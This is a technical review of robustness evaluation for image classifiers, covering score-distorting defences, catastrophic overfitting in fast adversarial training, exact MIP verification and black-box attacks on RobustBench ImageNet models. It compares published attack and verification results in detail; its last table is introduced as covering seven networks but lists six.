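The Dashed Line Defense cuts each interval into narrow strips. If L is the true lead and b the lower end of its interval of length τ, the displayed lead is

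b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b) in one set of strips, and
b + hτ − h(L − b) in the strips between them.

With the published settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, true leads of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 appear as 0.3, 0.6, 3.9, 3.2 and 2.5. Once a search reaches a lead of 5, every smaller positive lead looks worse, so it can escape only if a single change takes the lead below zero.

Fu and colleagues tried four tactics on the WideResNet. "Explore" accepts apparently worse changes with a fixed probability, while simulated annealing accepts them less often as the attack proceeds. The figures are accuracies in percent.

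| Square Attack tactic | No defence | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Switch direction | 5.9 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Explore | 36.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

Fu and colleagues take 60.9% accuracy as the defence's worst case. But simulated annealing left the network at 58.1% accuracy even without a defence, so it is a weak attack in either case, and the 60.9% may be due more to that weakness than to the defence.

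An attacker who knows τ and h can do better than the four tactics by using the formula to undo the distortion. Within an interval, the first set of strips always gives displayed leads of at least hτ above b, and the others give at most hτ, so the attacker can tell from the displayed lead which kind of strip it came from. A displayed lead of 0.3 is below 1.8, so the true lead is (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5. A displayed lead of 3.9 is above 1.8, so the true lead is (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3. Carlini and colleagues hold that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from secrets that are easy to replace and that queries cannot reveal.

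The result on the undefended network also limits the defended network's white-box robustness, because the defence never changes the predicted class. Every adversarial example that fools the undefended network fools the defended one too, so true robust accuracy on these images is at most 1.6%, about 71 points below the figure from standard Square Attack. A white-box attacker can remove the distortion and follow the gradients of the original scores. PGD run through the distorted scores would do badly, because the slope has the wrong sign in half of the strips. PGD and standard Square Attack could then fail for the same reason, so comparing their results would not reveal the problem.

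Hard-label attacks such as RayS ignore the scores, and Fu and colleagues say that their defence does not affect them. A hard-label search would therefore reveal the problem where a score-based one does not. Random noise is harder to avoid because it can also change the predicted labels that a hard-label attack depends on. In the same tests, adding noise of strength 0.01 to the input raised the WideResNet's accuracy under standard Square Attack from 1.6% to 46.4%.

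### Checks that need no better attack

A search over signs reveals a faulty gradient attack only if the search itself succeeds. Removing the limit on the perturbation provides a check without this weakness. If every pixel may take any value, the attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read marks on ballots. With ε at 255/255, an iterative gradient attack on cross-entropy still left one ResNet-20 at 16% accuracy. The paper concluded that the gradients were masked and went on to refine Auto-PGD. The check can still miss masked gradients, since the binary ResNet-18 had responded normally to a larger ε.

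*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more demanding test. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the attack. If the attack fails to find one, the attack is at fault. The original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere passed only 60% of these tests. The test works even when no available attack succeeds on the real defence, which is the case where comparing PGD with Square Attack is useless. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an attack may succeed with the new last layer and still fail with the original one.

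The same paper contrasts its active test with the passive indicators of Pintor and colleagues, which are values that suggest an evaluation has failed. Carlini and colleagues' checklist contains similar simple checks, such as whether PGD beats a single-step attack and whether its success has levelled off. These can indicate that an attack is unfinished or stuck without a second attack for comparison. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes low-compute measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients, rather than a yes-or-no test.

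None of these checks produces a better estimate of robust accuracy. That requires an adaptive attack, designed around the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) developed such attacks on thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They looked for reasons why each defence might still be vulnerable, first in its paper and then in its code, and built attacks to test those reasons. Replacing CrossMax with an average is an attack of this kind. A search over signs might show that gradients are misleading, but it would not identify CrossMax as the cause.

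Inspecting a defence's design can also fail to reveal why its gradients are masked. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in networks that are differentiable throughout and have no obvious cause of it, such as image compression. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five warning signs as proof of sound gradients. Defences that inject noise can mask their gradients without showing those signs.

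Automation could make adaptive attacks depend less on the evaluator's insight. Fu and colleagues cite a 2021 tool by Yao and colleagues that automates the design of such attacks, but note that researchers have mostly designed successful adaptive attacks assuming full access to the model, with little regard for the number of queries.

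## Networks trained only on corner perturbations

Adversarial training usually relies on PGD, which can stop anywhere in the perturbation box. A version that needs less computation takes one FGSM step from the clean image. Every training perturbation is then a corner of the box, except at pixels that reach the limit of the brightness range first. If training on corners is enough, the network should also resist PGD.

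FGSM training is attractive because it is fast. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) count two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eight for training with seven-step PGD. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8 and attacked them with 50-step PGD and ten random restarts. The second column below was calculated for this report, using the fact that a pixel value that starts at random in its range and moves by α ends at an edge with probability α/(2ε).

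| Training attack | Pixel values at an edge | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 100% | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 62.5% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 100% | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Varies | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Both FGSM runs that trained only on corners ended with no robustness. Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples need to span the whole box, because a network that sees only changes of −ε, 0 and ε learns to resist only those values. They also ran PGD against a failed network and found that more of PGD's changes were between 0 and ε in size than when it attacked a robust network.

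### From 40% to zero in one epoch

Networks trained with FGSM become robust at first but suddenly lose that robustness later in training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it on a ResNet-18. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

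Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. It equals 1 when the loss is linear. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient's direction elsewhere in the box.

A developer who measures only accuracy under FGSM sees an improvement. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under this attack dropped. A network trained this way, with FGSM starting from the clean image, kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD but had only 71.14% without an attack.

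A very short PGD run can also miss the collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 25 batches and found that the main drop took only 75 batches. Afterwards, accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2 rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD fooled the network on nearly every image.

### Corners found in several steps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the claim that training needs points inside the box. They ran ten-step PGD on each training image, then moved every pixel value to an edge of its allowed range, so the network trained only on corners. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. These are averages over five runs, and the difference between the two PGD training methods is smaller than the spread between runs.

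Training only on corners was therefore enough, at least for this network and this ε. The attack used in the test could stop anywhere in the box, but it did no better against the corner-trained network. FGSM training lacks a good way to choose the corner because it relies on one gradient, which the network can learn to make misleading.

Moving the pixels to the limits of their allowed range may have changed little, since PGD's perturbations on robust networks already lie mostly at those limits. If so, ordinary PGD training is close to training on corners.

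The random start must then help for some reason other than variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that it shortens the perturbation. The average squared change per pixel value is

−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3,

which for α = 10 and ε = 8 is about 50, the same as moving every value by 7. So they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7, which yields only corners of a slightly smaller box. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. A shorter step helps because the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate near the image.

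*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, a 2022 paper, also reports that the random start only delays the collapse, from epoch 20 to epoch 70. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the opposite of the CIFAR-10 pattern: random-start training collapsed to 0.1%, while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different seeds, so this may have been chance.

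### Failure partway to the corner

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked at what happens between the image and FGSM's corner. They tested 100 points along the line

x + k·ε·sign(∇ₓL), with k between 0 and 1.

Their measure, distortion, is the share of images that the network misclassifies somewhere along this line, counting only images it classifies correctly at both ends. The one-pixel example, with its peak halfway to the corner, is such a case. Distortion stayed at zero throughout training with two-step PGD and with TRADES. In random-start FGSM training, it appeared when accuracy under PGD collapsed, vanished when that accuracy temporarily recovered, and returned with the final collapse.

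*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) confirms the pattern with FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length. Longer steps do more damage to a robust network, but shorter steps do more damage after the collapse.

The next table gives Kim and colleagues' results on the CIFAR-10 test set after 200 epochs, averaged over three runs. The transfer attack used PGD on a different network that had ordinary training.

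| Training method | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | Transfer | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 86.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 85.6% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The collapsed network is more accurate under FGSM than without an attack. When Kim and colleagues applied FGSM only to images that the network already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%, almost the same as without an attack. The gain therefore came from images that the network misclassified before FGSM changed them. FGSM uses the true label, so this is probably the label leaking that Feature Scattering was designed to avoid.

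In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation that treats the collapse as a weak form of backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. They report that collapsed networks respond to universal patterns that distinguish the classes.

Kim and colleagues blame the fixed size of the training perturbation rather than its direction. Their method computes one FGSM direction, tests the network at c equally spaced points along it, and trains on the point nearest the clean image that the network gets wrong. With c = 3, for example, if the network is right a third of the way along and wrong at two thirds, the method trains on the second point. If the network classifies every point correctly, the method uses the full step, and if the network already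 gets the clean image wrong, the method trains on the clean image.

Choosing the perturbation size separately for each image makes the average perturbation small early in training and larger later. To check whether that schedule was all that mattered, Kim and colleagues gave ordinary random-start training the same average size at each epoch. It still collapsed, so the per-image choice was important.

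Their diagnosis is incomplete, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's corner-trained network also used only full-size perturbations and did not collapse. A fixed size seems to cause collapse when the direction comes from a single unreliable gradient. A developer can then prevent this by improving the direction with more PGD steps or by searching along that direction for a better size.

Adjusting the perturbation size takes less compute but gives less robustness. In the table above, Kim and colleagues' method scores seven points lower than seven-step PGD under AutoAttack. In Pan's comparison of about 20 fast training methods, it reaches 38.33%, a point more than plain FGSM training when both keep the weights that did best on validation images. *SORA* (2026) criticises the method's extra forward passes and fixed set of distances, and proposes an adaptive step size that adds almost no compute.

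### What a test at full radius could miss

A sign-pattern search tests hundreds or thousands of corners, while FGSM tests only one. Kim and colleagues' results show that collapsed networks resist the corner FGSM picks, but other corners might still fool them. The corner-training experiment gives some reason to expect this. If a network could easily learn to classify every damaging corner correctly while failing inside the box, training on PGD's corners should have produced such a network, but it did not.

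Other evidence suggests that the weakness of collapsed networks lies inside the box. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that more than 30% of the perturbation's signs changed between attack steps on these networks, compared with as few as 10% on more robust ones. When the signs keep changing, the attack has no stable corner to move toward.

Running a sign-pattern search on its own against a collapsed network would settle the matter, but there seems to be no published result of such a test. Kim and colleagues report 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack runs last in that suite, and the gradient attacks had probably left almost no images for it to attack. Pan also reports AutoAttack accuracies for collapsed CIFAR-10 networks, but no separate figure for Square Attack. Croce and Hein did run Square Attack separately on an MNIST network with fast FGSM training, but that network had not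 collapsed.

An evaluator could catch this failure by running a corner search at several radii. The box for ε = 4 lies inside the box for ε = 8, so any image fooled at the smaller radius also counts as a failure at the larger one, and true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If a search left 30% accuracy at ε = 4 and 80% at ε = 8, the second figure would have to be too high.

RayS already varies the radius, but its quick check at a single distance can miss errors closer to the image. Testing each pattern at a few distances would reduce this risk but require more queries, and it could still miss errors in a narrow interval between those distances.

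### Training against a sign-pattern search

The obstacle to replacing FGSM with a sign-pattern search in training is the amount of computation the search needs. It might otherwise be a good replacement because it compares actual losses at the corners, so it can identify a damaging corner among those it tries even when the gradient is misleading.

Kim and colleagues count a forward pass and a backward pass as one unit of computation each. FGSM training therefore takes four units per image, two for the attack and two for the weight update, and seven-step PGD training takes 16. Training with a search of q queries takes q + 2 units, because each query is a forward pass, so 500 queries would need about 31 times as much computation as seven-step PGD.

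Forward passes on their own run faster than this count suggests, because the computer does not have to store values for a backward pass. Increasing c from 2 to 4 in Kim and colleagues' method lengthened training from 3.5 to 4.4 hours, or about 0.45 hours per extra forward pass. At that rate, 100 queries per image would add about 45 hours, whereas seven-step PGD training took 11.1 hours in total. The roughly 2,700 queries that SignHunter averaged on the CIFAR-10 challenge network would add about 50 days.

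The search would need fewer queries early in training, while the network is still easy to fool, and more as training succeeds. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), Square Attack needed an average of 217, 78 and 31 queries on three ImageNet networks with ordinary training. Stopping at the first error would save queries but give training examples with a lower loss than a full search could find.

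No published work seems to have tried adversarial training against SignHunter, Square Attack or a similar search. The available evidence suggests that the gain on CIFAR-10 would be small. Restricting PGD training to corners changed accuracy by only 0.16 points. Using a more thorough attack during training also made little difference at ε = 8, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 48.43% accuracy with two-step PGD training and 50.04% with ten-step. At ε = 16, the same change raised accuracy from 9.92% to 33.24% because some two-step runs collapsed.

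A stronger training attack therefore seems most useful where the weaker one leads to collapse. MNIST might be a better dataset for a sign-pattern search, since its perturbation box is wide and Square Attack often beat gradient attacks there. Its images are also small, so each query takes little compute.

The network could still overfit to the way the search picks its signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that training on one single-step attack was enough to make a network resist all the single-step attacks tested, but Wong and colleagues write that iterative attacks defeated such training. A network trained on Square Attack's stripes and squares might learn to resist mainly blocky patterns.

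### Cheaper protection against collapse

Developers can also prevent the collapse while keeping FGSM. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty when the gradient at an image differs in direction from the gradient at a random point in its box. FGSM training with this penalty reached 47.58% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 and did not collapse even at ε = 32. Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

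The problem was easiest to trace in a tiny network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. No single filter was found to be responsible in deep networks.

Another option is to train with FGSM and switch to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a network trained this way recovered each time and ended up robust.

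More recently, researchers have looked for the cause of the collapse inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that collapsed networks have almost completely lost the features that several classes share, though this loss may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Zhao and colleagues use their backdoor explanation to propose repairs, including ordinary fine-tuning of a collapsed network and a penalty on unusually large deviations in its weights.

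Pan instead describes the collapse as a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss. After the collapse, he tested points on the line between the current weights and a running average of recent weights, which was still robust. Accuracy under PGD fell by 69 to 77% along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. This small change in loss is hard to reconcile with the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw. Pan used label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for correct answers and may hide part of the change.

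His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. He combined this with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights, which took about twice as long.

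The reset was needed in only one of the four runs, and Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also has to come early enough. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, it came one epoch later in that run, after the running average had started to deteriorate, and the network finished at 7.94%. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts there too.

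## Networks small enough for an exact answer

For small networks, a complete verifier can find adversarial examples that every attack in a comparison misses. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example in the perturbation box or proves that none exists, so running it on every test image gives the true robust accuracy.

### From ReLU units to binary variables

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turned the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit, the verifier first computes lower and upper limits l and u on the unit's input z across the whole box. The unit is linear if it is always off and outputs zero, which happens when u is zero or less, or if it is always on and outputs z, which happens when l is zero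 or more.

A unit whose input can have either sign needs a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then tie the output y to z:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs of zero or less. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first allows only inputs of zero or more. Together the two cases reproduce the unit exactly.

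The solver starts by letting a take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. The unit can then produce outputs that the real network can't. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but a = 0.4 allows any output up to 1.2. If the network still classifies the image correctly with these extra outputs allowed, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, sets a to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and tries again. Tight limits l and u allow fewer extra outputs, so the first attempt is more likely to succeed. With l = −20 and u = 30, the output at z = 0 could reach 12 instead of 1.2.

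These binary variables record which units are on, while each pixel can still take any value in its range. Each on-off pattern covers a whole region of the box, and the network is linear in that region, whereas each pattern in a sign-pattern search is a single corner of the box.

### How much PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues attacked and verified networks on all 10,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. Two of the MNIST networks below were adversarially trained with PGD. The others had certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss under an attack. A range in the last column means the verifier ran out of time on some images.

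| Training | Images | ε | ReLU units | Error, no attack | Error, PGD | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | MNIST | 0.1 | 400 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Adversarial | MNIST | 0.1 | 4,804 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% |
| Certified | MNIST | 0.1 | 4,804 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Certified | MNIST | 0.2 | 4,804 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Certified | MNIST | 0.3 | 4,804 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
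| Certified | MNIST | 0.4 | 4,804 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| Certified | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6,244 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% |
| Certified | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 107,496 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% |

On the smallest network, 572 correctly classified images had an adversarial example, and PGD missed 71 of them, or about one in eight. On the four MNIST networks with certified training, the share of such images that PGD missed grew with ε, from 11% at ε = 0.1 to 43% at ε = 0.4.

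PGD failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Every adversarial example for these images lies close to the surface of the box, though not necessarily close to a corner. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that fewer random starting points lead to an adversarial example for such images. They also warn that a developer could train a network to keep its adversarial examples just inside the limit, which would make it look robust under PGD.

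The number of units is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The second and third networks in the table have the same architecture, but the verifier needed 136 seconds per image for the adversarially trained one and 3.5 seconds for the other. The adversarially trained network had an average of 546 units that could be either on or off, compared with 121 for the other. The largest network was quick to verify because certified training had fixed the state of 98% of its units, but it misclassified 73% of images without any attack.

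### Attacking through the on-off patterns

PGD's misses might mean only that the run was weak. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a much stronger baseline of two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, followed by AutoAttack. They then gave the surviving images to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors.

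Their tests included both CIFAR-10 networks from the table above. On the smaller one, the attacks raised the error to 49.85%, and the verifier proved that every remaining image was robust. PGD's earlier shortfall of about 1.6 points on this network was therefore a weakness of that PGD run, not a limit on what attacks can find. On the larger network, the attacks raised the error to 77.56%, and one image remained undecided. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so these results don't separate the effect of gradient attacks from that of searches over signs.

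For 3,200 images across six other networks, the attacks found no adversarial example and the verifier could not prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues built an attack for these hard cases. It uses branch and bound, splitting on units as a mixed-integer solver does. In each branch, α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the true class's lead over a wrong class. A positive bound rules the branch out, because no perturbation in it can cause that error.

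A verifier has to rule out every branch, so it usually works on the branch with the worst bound and builds a wide, shallow tree. The attack needs only one adversarial example, so it follows branches deep into the tree. It fixes eight units at a time, which gives 256 branches, and keeps a sample that favours those with the lowest bounds. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising branches.

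A second search starts from near misses, perturbed images that PGD had brought close to an error. If a unit is on in all the near misses, or off in all of them, the attack keeps that setting. The solver then searches for the best combination of settings for the remaining units. On network B below, this second search raised the number of images fooled from 10 to 32, so the exact method relied heavily on PGD's earlier results.

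The table gives results for all six networks. Networks A to E had adversarial training, and F had ordinary training. One of the five adversarially trained networks also had certified training. The general solver and the branch-and-bound attack each had up to an hour per image.

| Network | ε | Proven accuracy | Accuracy, PGD and AutoAttack | Hard cases | Fooled by general solver | Fooled by branch and bound |
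|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, MNIST | 0.3 | 81.71% | 82.18% | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| B, MNIST | 0.3 | 67.46% | 73.62% | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| C, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 47.48% | 48.99% | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| D, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 49.65% | 52.30% | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| E, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.35% | 53.49% | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| F, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 9.00% | 21.07% | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

Branch and bound fooled the networks on 88 of the 3,200 images. Its successful attacks took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the general solver. The extra successes lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.32 points on any network.

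Network A is a scaled-down variant of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which SignHunter attacked. Its true robust accuracy lies between 81.71% and 81.98%, so the strongest conventional attacks overestimated it by less than half a point. On network E, the proven lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound from the best attack still differ by about nine points. Branch and bound's low success rate suggests that many of the remaining images are robust, but failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that an image is robust.

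Zhang and colleagues also ran Square Attack on the hard cases with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, far more than in AutoAttack. It fooled network A on four images and network B on three, while branch and bound found 52 adversarial examples on the same two networks. Square Attack fooled none of the CIFAR-10 networks. A search over signs can therefore find adversarial examples that PGD missed with 500 restarts, at least in the wide MNIST box.

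An attack can also use the on-off structure by moving directly through the regions where the network is linear. Croce and Hein (2018) proposed such an attack in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* because exact mixed-integer methods did not scale to large networks. They argue that their attack is less vulnerable to defences aimed at other properties of the network because it relies on the network's geometry.

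### Why the worst point can lie off the corners

Neither Tjeng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how often the worst perturbation was at a corner of the box. Their encoding shows why it need not be at one. The perturbations that share one on-off pattern form a region bounded partly by the sides of the box and partly by creases, where a unit's input is zero. A wrong class's lead over the true class is linear in this region, so it is highest at one of the region's corners. That corner may lie on a crease, away from the corners of the box.

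Take two pixels whose changes run from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L = 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 4·relu(δ₁ + δ₂ − 1).

The loss is 1, 1, −1 and −5 at the four corners of the box. Its highest value in the box is 3, at (1, 0), which lies on the crease.

Only one pixel in this example stops partway through its range. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note that optimising a linear function over a box cut by one linear constraint is a continuous knapsack problem. The best way to fill a knapsack with divisible goods is to pack those with the highest value per kilogram first, so only the last item has to be split. Similarly, one crease leaves at most one pixel between the ends of its range.

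This extends to many creases. With n pixels, a corner of a region is a point where n independent conditions hold exactly. Each pixel at an end of its range gives one condition, and each crease through the point gives another. So at some worst-case point, the number of pixels strictly between the ends of their ranges is at most the number of creases through that point. Only units that can switch on or off within the box produce creases.

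Tjeng and colleagues counted an average of 55 of these units per image in the smallest adversarially trained MNIST network, so on average at least 729 of the 784 pixels in some worst-case perturbation were at an end of their range. This minimum is about 2,700 of 3,072 pixel values for the smaller CIFAR-10 network, but only 238 of 784 pixels for the adversarially trained MNIST network with 4,804 units. The actual number at the ends may be much higher, because few of the possible creases need to pass through the worst point.

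So worst-case perturbations on the easily verified networks are close to sign patterns, which fits what Moon and colleagues saw when they ran PGD to convergence. A nearby sign pattern may still fail as an attack, since the last few pixels can determine whether the classifier errs.

An exact solver could measure how often that happens. Adding a binary variable bᵢ for each pixel and requiring

δᵢ = ε(2bᵢ − 1)

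would restrict the search to corners. Solving each image with and without this requirement would show how many images have adversarial examples only elsewhere in the box. Neither group reports such a run, although the smallest networks seem well suited to it.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks. Each input can range from 0 to 1, but a counterexample has to set every input to exactly 0 or 1, so all counterexamples are at corners of the input region. As with MaxCut, the right corner can still be hard to find.

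### Discrete search on binarised networks

Binarised networks are a more natural target for discrete search. Their weights are +1 or −1, and each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its input. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is with a defence that rounds brightness values, so gradient attacks have to replace the sign function with a smooth substitute.

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) formulates the attack as a mixed-integer program. The binary variables again describe the hidden units, and the perturbation is continuous. Solving the program exactly soon became too slow as the networks grew. With ε = 0.01 on MNIST, it took an average of 27 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds with 200 units per layer.

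Their faster method, IProp, works backwards through the network. It first finds which settings of the last hidden layer would most favour a chosen wrong class. It then uses a solver to find settings of the previous layer that would produce them, and repeats this until it reaches the image, where it looks for a permitted perturbation. Producing every ideal setting at once usually requires too large a change to the image, so IProp starts by trying to correct 5% of the layer's units, and halves that number after five attempts without progress.

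Khalil and colleagues compared IProp with repeated FGSM on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The networks had two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 units. IProp fooled nearly every network on more images than FGSM did. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger perturbations. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second FGSM run could raise its success rate further, so the substitute gradients were still useful.

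This supports searching over discrete units, but not over the signs of the perturbation, because the worst perturbation of a binarised network can also lie inside the box. The experiment also used a weak gradient baseline. Gupta and Ajanthan later broke other binary networks with PGD by rescaling the scores.

### What verifiers can settle now

The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe gives an idea of the network sizes that verifiers now attempt. Its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks used residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allowed 100 seconds per image. One ImageNet network had 138 million parameters, but some of its test cases changed only a single pixel. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool could settle every case.

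Architecture and training still limit which networks are practical to verify. The competition's vision transformers, a newer design for image classifiers, had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because their developers expected larger ones to be too hard to verify. The developers tested them with ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming only on smaller networks and otherwise uses branch and bound with fast approximate bounds.

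Those bounds have improved since Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps between proof and attack in 2022. Clip-and-Verify, which is part of the winning tool, uses the constraints from each split to shrink the region left to check. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems and higher proven accuracy on several benchmarks. The nine-point gap on network E has therefore probably narrowed, but measuring by how much would require a new run on the same network.

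The competition also included a benchmark made to catch faulty verifiers. Its developers trained a network with 1.7 million parameters so that every test case has a counterexample that PGD has difficulty finding. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases probably has a bug. A standard gradient attack can therefore miss adversarial examples even in a plain ReLU network, if someone has trained the network to hide them.

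Exact verification is still impractical for large robust image classifiers, so attacks remain the only practical way to estimate their robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues intended their attack for networks that a verifier can already handle, and explicitly not for large vision models.

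## Black-box attacks on current robust ImageNet models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. Square Attack, which searches over signs, did best of these in their main comparison, but it fooled the networks on less than half as many images as AutoAttack did.

### Thirteen attacks, two of them searches over signs

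Nine of the 13 are transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on another network, called the surrogate. Two more combine surrogates with queries. TREMBA learns a compact description of useful perturbations from its surrogates and searches within it, using about 4,000 queries. BASES attacks ten surrogates at once and uses about 20 queries to adjust how much weight each one gets.

Only Square Attack and SignFlip work entirely by querying the target network, and each was allowed 1,000 queries per image. SignFlip, a hard-label attack, starts from a large perturbation that already fools the network, then repeatedly shrinks it and flips the signs of a few entries at random. Djilani and colleagues cite SignHunter and RayS but do not test them.

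The experiments used ε = 4/255 and 5,000 validation images. The table gives success rates in percent for the seven networks with published figures for both sign searches. The last column covers the transfer attacks, TREMBA and BASES. All surrogates had ordinary training.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Best other black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 | 4.06 |
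| ResNet50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 | 3.56 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 | 3.22 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 | 1.38 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
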